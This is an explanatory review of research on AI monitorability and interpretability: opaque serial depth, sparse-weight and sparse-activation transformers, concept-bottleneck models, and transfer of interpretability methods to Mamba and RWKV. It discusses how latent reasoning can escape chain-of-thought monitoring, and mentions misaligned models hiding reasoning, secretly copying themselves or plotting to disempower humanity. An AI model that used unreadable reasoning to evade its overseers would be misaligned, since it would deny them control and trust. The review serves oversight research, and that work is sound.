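In September 2026, Sheffield and colleagues proposed a stricter rule for what counts as readable. They work at Redwood Research, an AI safety group, and wanted a measure that companies could report and outsiders could check. A node is natural-language-rooted if it meets these conditions:

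- The model learned in pretraining to produce output there that people can understand. Code, images and audio count as well as prose.
- The node produces only tokens that got their meaning from that training, apart from a few markers with a known purpose, such as one for the end of a text.
- Developers have not changed the system so that it treats the tokens as a different kind of data.

Gradient descent also must not pass back through the tokens, because it would then adjust them as if they were internal numbers. NLS depth is the length of the longest path that avoids all natural-language-rooted nodes.

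The condition about tokens excludes models that reason in an invented vocabulary. Their chain of thought consists of separate symbols, like ordinary text, but the symbols never had a human meaning. The condition about kinds of data excludes systems that convert their internal numbers into text and back between all their steps. Researchers can train one network to do the first conversion and another to reverse it. Every intermediate state in such a system would look like prose but serve only as a code for the numbers.

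Sheffield and colleagues also simplify the circuits. A gate can be any function of two 32-bit numbers, and a circuit can have at most 10²⁶ gates. This fixed limit replaces the polynomial one, which makes sense only for a family of networks of increasing size, not a single model.

A developer can determine NLS depth before training because its conditions depend on the plan for how the model will learn to write, what it can output, and how the system will use that output. Ordinary later training therefore does not change the depth, whether it makes the chain of thought easier to monitor, as Anwar and colleagues' training did, or makes it illegible.

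Sheffield and colleagues considered requiring the text to stay legible but decided against it. A developer could not be sure of meeting that requirement until training was over, and companies would have a reason to train the chain of thought to look like clean English, which might make it less honest. Omitting the requirement keeps the measure predictable, but it leaves out a large part of monitorability.

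NLS depth also depends on training as well as architecture. A transformer that reasons in English and one that reasons in an invented vocabulary can have almost the same structure, but if each writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning, the NLS depth of the second is about 1,000 times greater. The difference comes from how the tokens got their meaning during training.

### The trend in open-weight models

For a standard transformer with L layers, width d and a text of S tokens, Sheffield and colleagues give the approximation

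NLS depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17),

with the logarithms rounded up. For Gemma 3 1B this gives 26 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976, close to the 1,954 they found by a detailed calculation.

They found that no open-weight model that reasons in text had an NLS depth above 17,000. Depth has risen roughly with the fourth root of the number of weights a model uses for each token, so doubling it takes about 16 times as many weights. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, they expect depth to grow by about 22% a year and double every three to four years. Developers have mostly given models more steps by letting them write more text.

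Latent reasoning would break this trend. If Gemma 3 1B fed its internal numbers back for ten steps before writing anything, its NLS depth would be about 19,500, higher than that of any of the much larger models. Errors of a factor of two in the bounds hardly matter for a change this big.

Smaller differences in NLS depth need more careful interpretation. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has an unusually high NLS depth because each of its 61 layers twice runs a rescaling procedure of about 100 steps, which adds 12,200 to the total. The procedure handles only 16 numbers at a time and has no learned weights, so it can't be doing hidden reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their definition. They consider Kimi-K3 a harder case because its depth comes from a recurrent form of attention that has learned weights. They think this makes it somewhat more worrying than a normal transformer, but less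 worrying than one that reached the same depth by stacking layers.

### Depth as a source of capability

Calculating opaque serial depth doesn't require a benchmark score, but the quantity may still be related to capability. Complexity theorists widely believe that some problems a computer can solve in a reasonable time still need many sequential steps, however many processors work on them. One example is planning a series of actions whose results are partly random. A model with little opaque serial depth should therefore struggle to do much of this planning in secret, but it should also struggle to do useful planning unless it can write out its steps.

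*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) shows that a transformer can tell whether two points in a graph are connected if its number of layers grows with just the logarithm of the input's length. Under standard conjectures, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't do this for inputs of every length. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) compared 132 language models and found that deeper ones generally did better, even after allowing for other measures of scale.

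A developer can partly avoid this trade-off by having the model write out some of its steps as readable text. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) argues that a transformer can solve inherently serial problems if it works through them in sequence, either by writing a chain of thought or by looping. Suppose two versions of a model take 2,000 serial steps per token and each writes 1,000 tokens. Both have a total serial depth of up to 2 million steps, but the opaque serial depth is 2,000 for the version that passes only text from token to token and 2 million for the one that also passes on its internal numbers.

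Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, built something close to this second version. A standard transformer returns only the chosen token to its first layer, while theirs also returns the numbers from its last layer. Total depth grows at the same rate in both, but much more of it can go unread in theirs. Their billion-weight models matched or came close to standard ones trained on about 1.5 times as much text, and often wrote shorter reasoning. Unread depth was therefore useful even though text could already carry a chain of the same length. Text carries only one token's worth of information from each step to the next, so a standard model has to write out its intermediate results or compute them again.

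The result also gives a rough estimate of the extra training needed to keep the reasoning in text. A model without the feedback would need about 50% more training text to do as well. The difference in computing power is smaller because the feedback requires extra passes through the model. In one of Wang and colleagues' schedules, 22% of the batches went through the model twice and 3% three times, an average of 1.28 passes. On these figures, a standard model would need about 17% more computing power, since 1.5 ÷ 1.28 is about 1.17. That would be a modest alignment tax, but nobody knows whether it would stay modest in a model hundreds of times larger.

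### How much of the depth a model uses

An upper bound can show that a model can't do more than a certain amount of unread reasoning in sequence, but the model may do far less. Csordás and colleagues found that in Llama 3.1 70B, the layers in the second half mostly refined the model's guess at the next token. Skipping them had little effect on later tokens. The model did not use the later layers more on problems that needed more steps. When the researchers compared a shallow model with a deeper one, each layer best matched the layer at the same relative position, which suggests that the deeper model spread the same work over more layers.

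*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) likewise found that models did not use more of their depth on harder tasks or after being trained to write long chains of thought. Current transformers may therefore be further from dangerous unread reasoning than their depth implies. But further training could teach a model to use more of its depth without changing the bound.

Researchers can also lower the bounds without changing the model. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' bound for Gemma 3 1B was 4,490, and Sheffield and colleagues reduced it to 1,954, partly by allowing more powerful gates and partly by running some of the rescaling in parallel with other work. They also packed two 16-bit numbers into each of a gate's two inputs, so that one gate could add four numbers at once. So if one design has a bound of 5,000 and another has a bound of 8,000, the second might still be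 shallower, because someone might find a better circuit for it. Sheffield and colleagues suggest that companies report depth as a multiple of a public model's, calculated in the same way. OpenAI's chief scientist has made a comparison of this kind, saying that the depth of GPT-6 Astra is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

### What a depth limit leaves out

Opaque serial depth is relevant to how well a model can be monitored, but it doesn't measure the model's goals. Changing a model's weights can change its goals completely without altering the bound on its depth, because the bound depends only on the structure of the computation. A model of any depth could therefore have the goal of deceiving its users or of helping them.

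A limit on depth makes a misaligned model easier to catch only if the harmful act takes a lot of sequential reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues think that starting a secret copy of an AI inside a company or plotting to disempower humanity would take that much, but they accept that some other harmful acts would not. Nobody has worked out how many reasoning steps a dangerous plan takes. A depth of 4,490 is hard to convert into such steps because it counts additions and multiplications, and a single layer uses more than 150 of them. Steven Byrnes objects to limiting how far ahead an AI searches because the dangerous plan might need fewer steps than the useful one, and his objection also applies to limiting depth.

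Depth also doesn't measure how much reasoning happens in parallel. A thousand deeply recurrent agents that exchange internal numbers could do far more unreadable computation than one agent, with little or no increase in depth. Sheffield and colleagues propose a separate measure, the total computation in the largest group of models that communicate without readable text. Unlike depth, this measure rises in proportion to a model's ordinary compute use, so it is harder to separate from capability.

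Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks companies to report opaque serial depth for all their most capable general-purpose models, including prototypes used only for research, and to let outsiders verify the figures. It treats depth as an incomplete proxy and suggests comparing it with how well a model performs without writing any reasoning and how well it performs overall. If a new architecture raised performance without written reasoning by more than past improvements of the same overall size did, that would be a warning that the gain came disproportionately from unread reasoning.

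This comparison takes capability into account directly, which a depth calculation can't do, but it needs a trained model and a reliable way to get the model's best performance without a chain of thought. A model that answers badly may be performing below its ability, and fine-tuning it on similar problems until it does well may give it a new ability.

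## Experiments that make language models more interpretable at equal performance

A developer can work out a design's opaque serial depth from its plans, but nobody can calculate in advance how hard its weights will be to understand, so researchers have to train models of each design and study their internals. In November 2025, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did this with two kinds of transformer that predicted text about equally well. One was an ordinary "dense" transformer, and in the other nearly all the weights were zero.

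The zero weights were meant to reduce superposition. A transformer seems to represent far more concepts than it has neurons, and the usual explanation is that it spreads each concept over many neurons and uses each neuron for many concepts. This is easy in a dense transformer, where every neuron connects to every channel (a position in the list of numbers passed from layer to layer). A neuron with only a few connections is much less able to help represent many concepts.

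### Training with most weights at zero

Gao and colleagues trained small transformers, similar in design to GPT-2, on Python code. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. The share they kept started at 100% and fell gradually over the first half of training. The sparsest models ended with about 1 in 1,000 weights nonzero.

To measure interpretability, the researchers wrote 20 small tasks in which the model chooses between two ways to continue code. In one, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string, because Python uses different syntax to add to each.

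They then looked for the smallest circuit that could do each task. They attached an on-off switch to every node, which could be a neuron or a single channel that an attention or MLP step reads or writes. A switched-off node stays at its average value over the training text, so it carries no information about the current input. Gradient descent adjusted the switches to keep both the errors and the number of active nodes low. Most comparisons used circuits with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. The researchers counted a model as more interpretable if these circuits had fewer connections.

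At equal pretraining loss, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than the dense model's, and the ratio stayed about the same when the researchers required more or less accuracy on the tasks. When they switched off only the nodes in a circuit, the sparse model's performance on that circuit's task collapsed.

### A circuit for closing strings

A small circuit could still be incomprehensible, so Gao and colleagues spent about a day on each of three circuits, which they had picked because they looked simple. The one for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and works in two steps:

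1. An early MLP step produces two signals. One is positive at any opening quotation mark. The other is positive at a double mark and negative at a single one.
2. When the string is about to end, an attention step uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal from it. A positive value makes the model write a double mark, and a negative value a single one.

The four main components of this circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues thought that someone could therefore have found the circuit by following the connections, without knowing the task beforehand. They were less hopeful about the other two circuits. The one that tracks a variable's type has components with 100 connections, and the researchers could explain it only in outline.

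### A circuit for counting brackets

In Python, a list inside another list ends with two closing brackets, while a simple list ends with one. The model therefore has to track how deeply the list is nested. Its circuit detects opening brackets, averages the detector's value over the text so far, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is above a threshold.

Anyone who understands this way of counting can see how it will fail. Suppose, for illustration, that the detector gives 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for anything else, and that the threshold is 0.15. After 10 tokens, the average is 0.2 for a nested list with two opening brackets and 0.1 for a simple list with one, so the model gets both right. But if the nested list runs to 20 tokens, its average falls to 0.1 and the model closes only one bracket. A stray opening bracket in a comment before a simple list would cause the opposite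 mistake, making the model close two brackets instead of one.

Gao and colleagues tried both tricks on the model, and both worked. The complete model failed on long lists, as did the extracted circuit and dense models of similar ability, whose circuits nobody had interpreted.

The researchers predicted behaviour on inputs they had not used to find the circuit, which is better evidence of understanding than the circuit's size. The result also complicates the comparison between designs. If sparse and dense models often solve problems in the same way, people could study the readable design and apply what they learn to the capable one, without deploying the readable one. One shared failure only hints that they do. There is some broader support, since sparse and dense models find the same tokens hard to predict, about as consistently as two dense models trained from different random starting points.

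### The frontier and its price

Gao and colleagues also drew a capability-interpretability frontier by training models of several sizes and degrees of sparsity. With the total number of weights fixed, setting more of them to zero produced the expected trade-off of smaller circuits and a higher pretraining loss. But when the researchers made a model wider and kept the same number of nonzero weights, its circuits got smaller and its loss fell. For example, 10 million nonzero weights average 1,000 per neuron in a model with 10,000 neurons, but only 100 per neuron in one with 100,000. The wider model is easier to follow, and training has more freedom in choosing which connections to keep.

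Making the models larger therefore improved both capability and interpretability, while training them on more text lowered the pretraining loss but generally made the circuits larger. Two developers who used the same extra computing power, one to widen the model and the other to train it on more text, could reach opposite conclusions about whether better models of this design are harder to understand.

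The frontier also depends on how one measures interpretability. A node is easiest to explain if it is either on or off, so Gao and colleagues tested how well circuits worked when each node could take only two values. The results were noisy, but models with more nonzero weights usually did better. The sparsest models had the smallest circuits, but more of the information in them depended on exactly how active each node was.

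A sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as an equally capable dense one. Better engineering could reduce some of this, for example by preventing the many neurons that stop responding to any input during training. But much of the difference comes from the hardware. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations per second in the units that multiply whole blocks of numbers, and only about 60 trillion in its other units. The block units can't skip zeros that are scattered at random, so most of their operations are multiplications by zero. Gao and colleagues argue that even a chip built for sparse models could not fully remove this disadvantage, because it would need extra space for wires that can carry any weight to any place.

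Developers are very unlikely to accept such a tradeoff, and Leo Gao and colleagues don't ask them to. Gao, the lead author, wrote in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that having to train new models is a downside of the method, but that the team accepts it because the method makes the circuits so clean.

The models are also small. Gao and colleagues found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable, whereas Gemma 3 1B, a small model by modern standards, has a billion weights. The tasks are simple too. In a comment on Gao and colleagues' announcement, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo said that the circuitry for a model's high-level goals and principles presumably involves far more than two neurons and two attention channels. Developers would most like to read that circuitry, and nobody knows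 whether the sixteenfold advantage applies to it.

### Connecting a sparse model to a dense one

Gao and colleagues hope to avoid this drawback by using a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the two models side by side, connected by "bridges", small networks that translate one model's activations into the other's before each attention and MLP step. They trained the pair to predict text well even when the computation began in one model and finished in the other.

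In their first test, they gave the dense model code with a double quotation mark. They found the channel in the sparse model that records the type of mark, changed it to "single", and translated the change into the dense model's numbers. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A second test, about whether a line of code should end in a colon, also worked, but more weakly.

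The models had four layers, and Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary. They suggest building a sparse model for a narrow subject that matters for safety, such as deception, which would take less work than explaining everything a large model does. If this worked, the dense architecture would become more alignable without being changed.

### Whether the circuits are real

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, February 2026) repeated the experiment with two-layer models trained on simple English stories and mostly reproduced the main result. On two tasks about pronouns, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one. On a third task, deciding whether a sentence should end in a question mark, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and by a smaller margin.

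Drori then tested whether the circuits showed what the models were really doing, and found several reasons for doubt. In one test, the circuit had to complete phrases such as "when leo went to the woods," with "is" if the name was a man's and "when" if it was a woman's. Training on stories should not teach a model this rule. The search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it more than 95% of the time, compared with about 10 nodes for choosing the right pronoun. The search had created this mechanism by choosing which nodes to switch off.

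Some nodes also changed function. One responded to male names in the complete model and to female names in the circuit. In another case, an attention step focused on the name in the complete model but spread its attention evenly in the circuit. The circuit compensated by using only nodes that respond to names.

Drori's most practical test used sentences like "when rita was at the house, alex hugged her". In all the examples used to search for circuits, the two people had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the pronoun to the first name or by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. When both people had the same gender, the complete model still gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%, so it can't have been relying on the second rule. But many of the 77 searches that reached the target accuracy found a circuit that used the second rule and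 was almost always wrong on same-gender sentences, which made it a misleading guide to how the model handles them.

Drori set the removed nodes to zero, while Gao and colleagues set them to their average values. Drori thinks averages may give more faithful circuits, but these would have around 100 nodes for a task as simple as choosing a pronoun. Gao and colleagues had acknowledged in an appendix that a stricter test, which gives the removed nodes values from other pieces of text, was much harder to pass. The evidence for the bracket circuit is stronger than for most, because predictions based on it held in the complete model.

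As Drori says, these results are a criticism of the search, not of sparse training. But the figure of 16 came from that search, and if the search finds circuits that are too small in both kinds of model, the true ratio could be larger or smaller. Drori proposes developing a search that finds faithful circuits and then checking whether the sparse models' circuits are still smaller. A commenter on Drori's post suggested that such a search might use an adversary, which would choose which discarded nodes to switch off to try to make the circuit fail. The discarded nodes could then no longer conveniently cancel each other out.

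The ratio also depends on how well researchers can analyse the dense model. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues, traces circuits using the MLP neurons of ordinary language models. It finds that these neurons give descriptions as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to re-express a model's activity as a combination of a few clearer features. Many researchers had trained sparse autoencoders because they assumed the neurons were too muddled to use. Better tools for dense models could narrow the gap between the designs.

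### Testing one weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied individual weights without searching for circuits. They removed a single weight from a complete model and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then used those places to write a short rule for when the weight matters, such as "the current word is 'import' or 'from'".

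To test a rule, the researchers removed the weight everywhere, then restored it only where the rule applied. This had to undo at least 75% of the damage from removing it, and restoring the weight only where the rule did *not* apply had to undo at most 25%. They also rejected any rule that applied to more than half the text, because a rule that is nearly always true would pass without explaining anything. Finally, they tested the remaining rules on text the language model had not seen.

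| Model | Weights with a rule that passed on one new text | Weights with a rule that passed reliably on ten |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense model | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages leave out weights that are zero. They also depend heavily on which language model writes the rules, differing by up to about 30 percentage points on the less strict tests, but the four models always ranked in the same order.

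One neuron in Gao and colleagues' model seems simply to detect numbers. It has nine nonzero input weights, and the rules for them showed that some matter for one-digit numbers and others for two- or three-digit numbers. Someone who looked only at when the neuron was active would have missed this.

The study has its own weaknesses as a comparison of designs. Drori's two models share an architecture apart from the sparsity, but Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim did not match them for capability. Removing one weight from a dense model also usually has an effect too small to distinguish easily from noise. Some of the difference therefore arises because dense models spread their computation over more weights, though the sparse models also did better among weights with similar effects. A rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it contributes, and at best about one in seven nonzero weights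 has a reliable rule.

### Limiting how many neurons are active

Another approach keeps all the connections but makes fewer neurons respond to each token. Anthropic tried this in 2022 with softmax linear units. Barez and colleagues explain that these units multiply each neuron's value by its share of a softmax, a function that gives most of the total to the largest value. If three neurons have the values 4, 1 and 1, the results are about 3.64, 0.05 and 0.05, so the ratio of the largest value to each of the others rises from 4 to about 80. Suppressing the smaller values in this way encourages neurons to specialise.

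More neurons came to represent a single concept, and, according to Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, the models predicted text as well as before. But the weak signals remained. A later step in the transformer rescales values to a standard size, which can make small values large again, so muddled information could still pass through neurons that looked almost inactive. The experiment is an early warning about proxies, because the models satisfied the constraint without becoming as interpretable as it was supposed to make them.

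A model can't do this if the weaker neurons are exactly zero. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained five-layer models on short children's stories and let only the most active neurons in each MLP step pass on a value. Their main model has 8,192 neurons per layer and uses 8 per token. To test a neuron, they had a language model describe it from passages that activate it strongly, then use only that description to sort 20 new passages by whether they activate the neuron. Guessing would score 0.5.

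| Model | Neurons per layer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, smallest | 256 | 0.565 |
| Dense, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | 0.605 |
| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | 0.667 |
| Sparse, 8 neurons active | 8,192 | 0.866 |

The dense model with the same loss does barely better than chance, while the sparse one does much better. The third row shows that extra width accounts for only a small part of the difference, although widening the dense model makes it more capable and more interpretable.

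The circuits were also small. Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model predicts "eat" with a probability of 98%, and 11 neurons are enough to reproduce 95% of that probability. The researchers tried 15 more prompts, and 14 of them needed no more than 50 neurons, with a median of 12. These counts include only MLP neurons and leave out the attention steps. Each circuit also covers only a single sentence, whereas each of Gao and colleagues' circuits has to work for a whole task.

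The price seems far lower than for sparse weights. From 35 models with different widths and numbers of active neurons, Korznikov and colleagues fitted the formula

loss = 1.696 × width^(−0.038) × active neurons^(−0.015),

with width in multiples of 256 neurons. Cutting the active neurons from 64 to 8 requires only about 2.3 times the width to keep the loss the same. That figure compares one sparse model with another, however. The matched pair in the table gives the cost of switching from an ordinary dense model, which is 8 times the width. Going even wider may not help much, because at twice the main model's width, 23% of the neurons almost never responded to anything. The largest of these models is still tiny, and nobody has shown that the formula holds for large ones.

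### Dividing a model into experts

A mixture-of-experts model sends each token to only a few of its experts, so most of the model is inactive at any moment. Leading developers already use this design because it saves computing power. If it also made models easier to understand, developers would get that benefit without giving anything up.

*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) found some evidence that neurons are easier to interpret in mixture-of-experts models than in dense ones. The researchers tested how well they could detect a concept from the activity of a few neurons. A single neuron was often almost enough in mixture-of-experts models but did much worse in dense models, though the gap narrowed as the test used more neurons. However, a neuron that reveals a concept may play no part in how the model uses it. Korznikov and colleagues also argue that the experts in these models still respond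 to several unrelated things.

In *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) designed a mixture-of-experts model to be interpretable. They reasoned that a very wide network with few active neurons is easy to interpret but takes too much compute to train directly, and that experts provide the width with less compute. They limited the number of active neurons inside each expert and sent each token to the experts in which the fewest neurons would respond. On chess and ordinary text, the model performed about as well as dense models and was considerably more interpretable.

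### Building a model around named concepts

Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models, chose the meanings of its model's parts beforehand, whereas all the designs above leave people to work them out. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights and more than 33,000 named concepts. The concepts range from broad subjects such as sport to narrow ones such as a particular way of counting votes, and include matters of style such as sarcasm.

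No list of concepts that large existed, so the company had software extract hundreds of millions of labels from documents, merge them into the final list, and mark where each concept occurs in over a trillion tokens of training text. In the model, a concept module sits between the last transformer layer and the choice of the next token. The score for each possible token is then an exact sum:

score = contributions of all the concepts + remainder.

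People can read off how much each concept contributed, and can strengthen or weaken a concept while the model runs.

Earlier models of this kind made every prediction from the named concepts alone. According to *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), this often made them less accurate, since no list of concepts covers everything useful for a task. Steerling-8B also has a separate part for concepts that nobody has named, as well as the remainder. These protect its performance, but they also let information affect predictions without passing through the named concepts.

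Madsen and colleagues measured how much the concept module reduces performance by training pairs of models with and without it, at four levels of computing power across a thousandfold range. They concluded that the reduction is small and fixed, so it doesn't grow with scale. The evidence that it is fixed is weaker than this suggests, because the fitted curves imply that, with unlimited computing power, one of the concept models would reach a loss of 1.19, against 1.86 for its ordinary counterpart. Nobody has suggested why naming concepts should make a model that much better. Madsen and colleagues point out that the long list of concepts handicaps the smallest models, which makes the curve look too steep. When they used the small models to predict the loss of Steerling-8B, they got 2.61, but the actual loss was 2.72.

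They also compared Steerling-8B with public models of similar size that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Its average benchmark score was within about 10% of theirs. This is a respectable result for a model that had the extra module throughout training, and far from the hundredfold penalty for sparse weights. But the models also differed in training data and in how they generate text, so the comparison doesn't isolate the concepts' effect on performance.

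The company reports that interpretability improves as the models grow. Larger models identified concepts more accurately and sent a larger share of each prediction through the concept module, about 88% in Steerling-8B. A standard transformer has no such module, so nobody can calculate these scores for it. Researchers can therefore use the pairs of models to compare capability with and without the module, but not to compare interpretability at equal capability, which was possible in the experiments on sparse weights and sparse neurons.

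The exact sum covers only the last step. Ordinary transformer layers below the concept module determine how active each concept will be. If the model recommended a risky investment, people could see that a concept such as "retirement savings" had contributed to the words, but the reasoning that activated it would be as hard to follow as in any other transformer. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim the whole model is understandable.

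A concept's name can also be incomplete. In their own example, a concept called "sports" also carries hidden information about gender. The sum would still give the concept's exact effect on each word, and weakening the concept would still change the output as predicted. But someone who weakened it to make the model talk less about football would also change how the model treats men and women, and the name would not indicate this.

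## The same interpretability and steering methods applied to different architectures

Steerling-8B's interpretability scores apply only to its own design, but some methods for reading or steering models work on more than one. Several groups have each applied one such method to existing models with different architectures and compared the results. This takes much less compute than training matched pairs, but a weak result may mean either that the architecture is harder to understand or steer, or that the method suits the architecture it was built for and works badly on others.

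### A human test of nine vision models

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested how well people could work out what single units in nine image classifiers respond to. Each participant saw nine images that activate a unit strongly and nine that activate it weakly, then chose which of two new images activates it more. Someone who noticed that the first nine images all contained fur, for example, would choose the new image with fur. Guessing would be right half the time. The researchers tested about 84 randomly chosen units from each model and showed each unit to 30 people, collecting more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed their quality checks.

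When the examples were real photographs, people chose correctly about 80% of the time, whichever model the unit came from. Larger models did no better, and neither did models trained on 400 million images instead of 1 million. The models' accuracy at classifying images ranged from about 60% to 85%, but the more accurate ones were no easier to interpret. The newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, did worse than GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old, though most differences between models were not statistically significant. By this measure, more capable models are not automatically more interpretable, and architecture makes little difference.

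The scores also overstate how well people understand the units. When the researchers chose new images that activated a unit slightly less strongly, people did much worse. The participants had recognised what activates a unit most, but did not understand how it usually behaves.

In other trials, the examples were artificial images, which a program generates by adjusting an image until it activates the unit strongly. Researchers had developed this technique mostly on GoogLeNet. Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted its most important settings for each model but could not adjust every setting, and they left out vision transformers because they knew of no method they trusted. On these trials, more accurate models tended to score lower. Their units may have been harder to understand, or the technique may have made worse images for them. A ResNet-50 trained to resist deliberately misleading images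 scored significantly higher on these trials than an ordinary ResNet-50, although the two have the same architecture.

### Transformer methods on Mamba and RWKV

A transformer processes each token using all the earlier ones, which takes a lot of computation in long texts. Mamba and RWKV are recurrent models that compress the earlier text into a state of fixed size. By 2024 they predicted text about as well as transformers of the same size, so a developer might have chosen them for their efficiency. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tried three methods developed for transformers on Mamba and RWKV.

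The first was steering with a vector, as with the medical chatbot that gave in to patients. The researchers used multiple-choice questions about seven behaviours, including sycophancy and accepting correction. In one question, the model must choose whether to consent to a change that would make it use more slang. For each behaviour, they computed a vector from answers that showed the behaviour and answers that didn't, then added or subtracted multiples of that vector while the model ran.

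The closest comparison was between a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba model and BTLM, a 3-billion-parameter transformer trained on the same text. Steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.20 in BTLM. It had little or no effect on several behaviours, such as sycophancy. Among larger models, RWKV responded less to steering than Llama 2 on some behaviours, but more consistently.

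Paulo and colleagues expected recurrent models to be easier to steer because they must fit everything they remember into a compact state. They therefore also tried adding a vector to the state, which is impossible in a transformer. In this first attempt, steering through the state worked, but adding vectors to both the state and the activations was only slightly better than using one vector, perhaps because changing the activations already changes the state.

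The second method reads predictions from the middle of a model. The simple version, the logit lens, passes a middle layer's output straight to the final step, which turns it into probabilities for the next token. The tuned lens first applies a small correction trained for each layer. With the tuned lens, predictions improved steadily with depth in all the architectures. The logit lens did much worse on Mamba's early layers because Mamba uses the same table of numbers to read tokens in and to write them out, so the lens recovers the token the model has just read instead of predicting the next one. A transformer can share its table in the same way, so the bad score is not evidence against recurrent models.

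The third method is meant to find knowledge that a model has but doesn't express. The researchers fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to make systematic errors when it mentioned Bob. They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the models' internal numbers for easy questions with Alice and tested them on hard questions with Bob. A good probe would identify the right answer even when the model gave the wrong one. The score is the chance that the probe ranks a true answer above a false one, so guessing gets 0.5. Averaged over eleven tasks and several kinds of probe, the score was 0.71 for Mamba and 0.67 for BTLM. Scores varied far more by task than by architecture, with both models averaging 0.92 on judging sentiment and about 0.5 on squaring numbers.

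The transformer did slightly better on a related test, which flags unusual internal activity when the model answers as Bob. Overall, Mamba was slightly harder to steer and slightly easier to probe. The closest comparison included only one model of each kind, so differences this small could easily be due to chance. The study also left out StripedHyena, a hybrid of recurrent layers and attention.

### Whether the two architectures learn the same features

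A method is more likely to carry over between architectures if the models represent the same things. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) compared a small transformer, Pythia-160M, with a Mamba model of similar size trained on the same text. They trained sparse autoencoders on both models to split each one's activity into separate features. They then ran a million tokens through the models and matched each transformer feature to the Mamba feature whose activity correlated most closely with it.

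The average correlation was 0.74. This is hard to interpret alone, because autoencoders can find somewhat different features each time someone trains them, even on the same model. The researchers therefore made two more comparisons:

| What they compared with the transformer's features | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| A second set of autoencoders on the same transformer | 0.81 |
| Autoencoders on a transformer trained from a different random start | 0.76 |
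| Autoencoders on Mamba | 0.74 |

Retraining the autoencoders accounts for most of the shortfall from a perfect 1. Retraining the transformer lowers the average by another 0.05, and switching to Mamba lowers it by only 0.02 more. A repeat with RWKV gave similar results. Individual neurons hardly matched between the transformer and Mamba, so someone comparing neurons would have concluded that the models had almost nothing in common.

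This agreement fits the hypothesis that capable models converge on the same concepts, but correlations near 1 mostly belonged to simple features that respond to a single token, such as a punctuation mark. Features with more complex meanings, which are more relevant to safety, matched less well. The models are also very small, and the autoencoders may have missed rare features that differ more between models.

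The researchers also studied how Mamba repeats a pattern. If a text contains "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada" again, a model should predict "Lovelace". In a transformer, one attention step records at "Lovelace" that the previous token was "Ada". When "Ada" appears again, another attention step finds this record and copies "Lovelace". Mamba also stores the pair and retrieves it later, but it writes the pair into its state one token late, at the token after "Lovelace". When the researchers replaced what entered the state at "Lovelace", the prediction hardly changed, but doing the same at the next token sharply lowered the model's score for "Lovelace". A researcher who tested only the position where a transformer keeps this information would have missed the mechanism in Mamba.

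### A test that may favour mixture-of-experts models

A borrowed method can also make a new architecture look better than it is. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) reports that mixture-of-experts models keep concepts more separate than dense ones at a comparable loss, but only in toy models with artificial data. *The Expert Strikes Back* tested how well a few neurons could reveal a concept in 12 real language models, using 58 concepts such as parts of speech and features of computer code. The advantage of mixture-of-experts models was larger in those that use a smaller share of their experts for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 6%, did better than Mixtral-8x7B, which uses 25%. OLMoE, which uses 1 billion weights at a time, also did better than the dense OLMo-7B, which uses 7 billion.

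For each concept, however, the researchers tested every layer, and every expert in each layer of the mixture-of-experts models, and kept the best result. A model with dozens of experts in each layer has dozens more chances to contain a good neuron. They also tested each expert only on the tokens the model had sent to it, so some of the sorting had happened before the test began, while a neuron in a dense model had to pick out the concept from all the text. They matched most of the models by the number of weights in use, not by capability, so the comparison doesn't show which design is more interpretable at equal capability.

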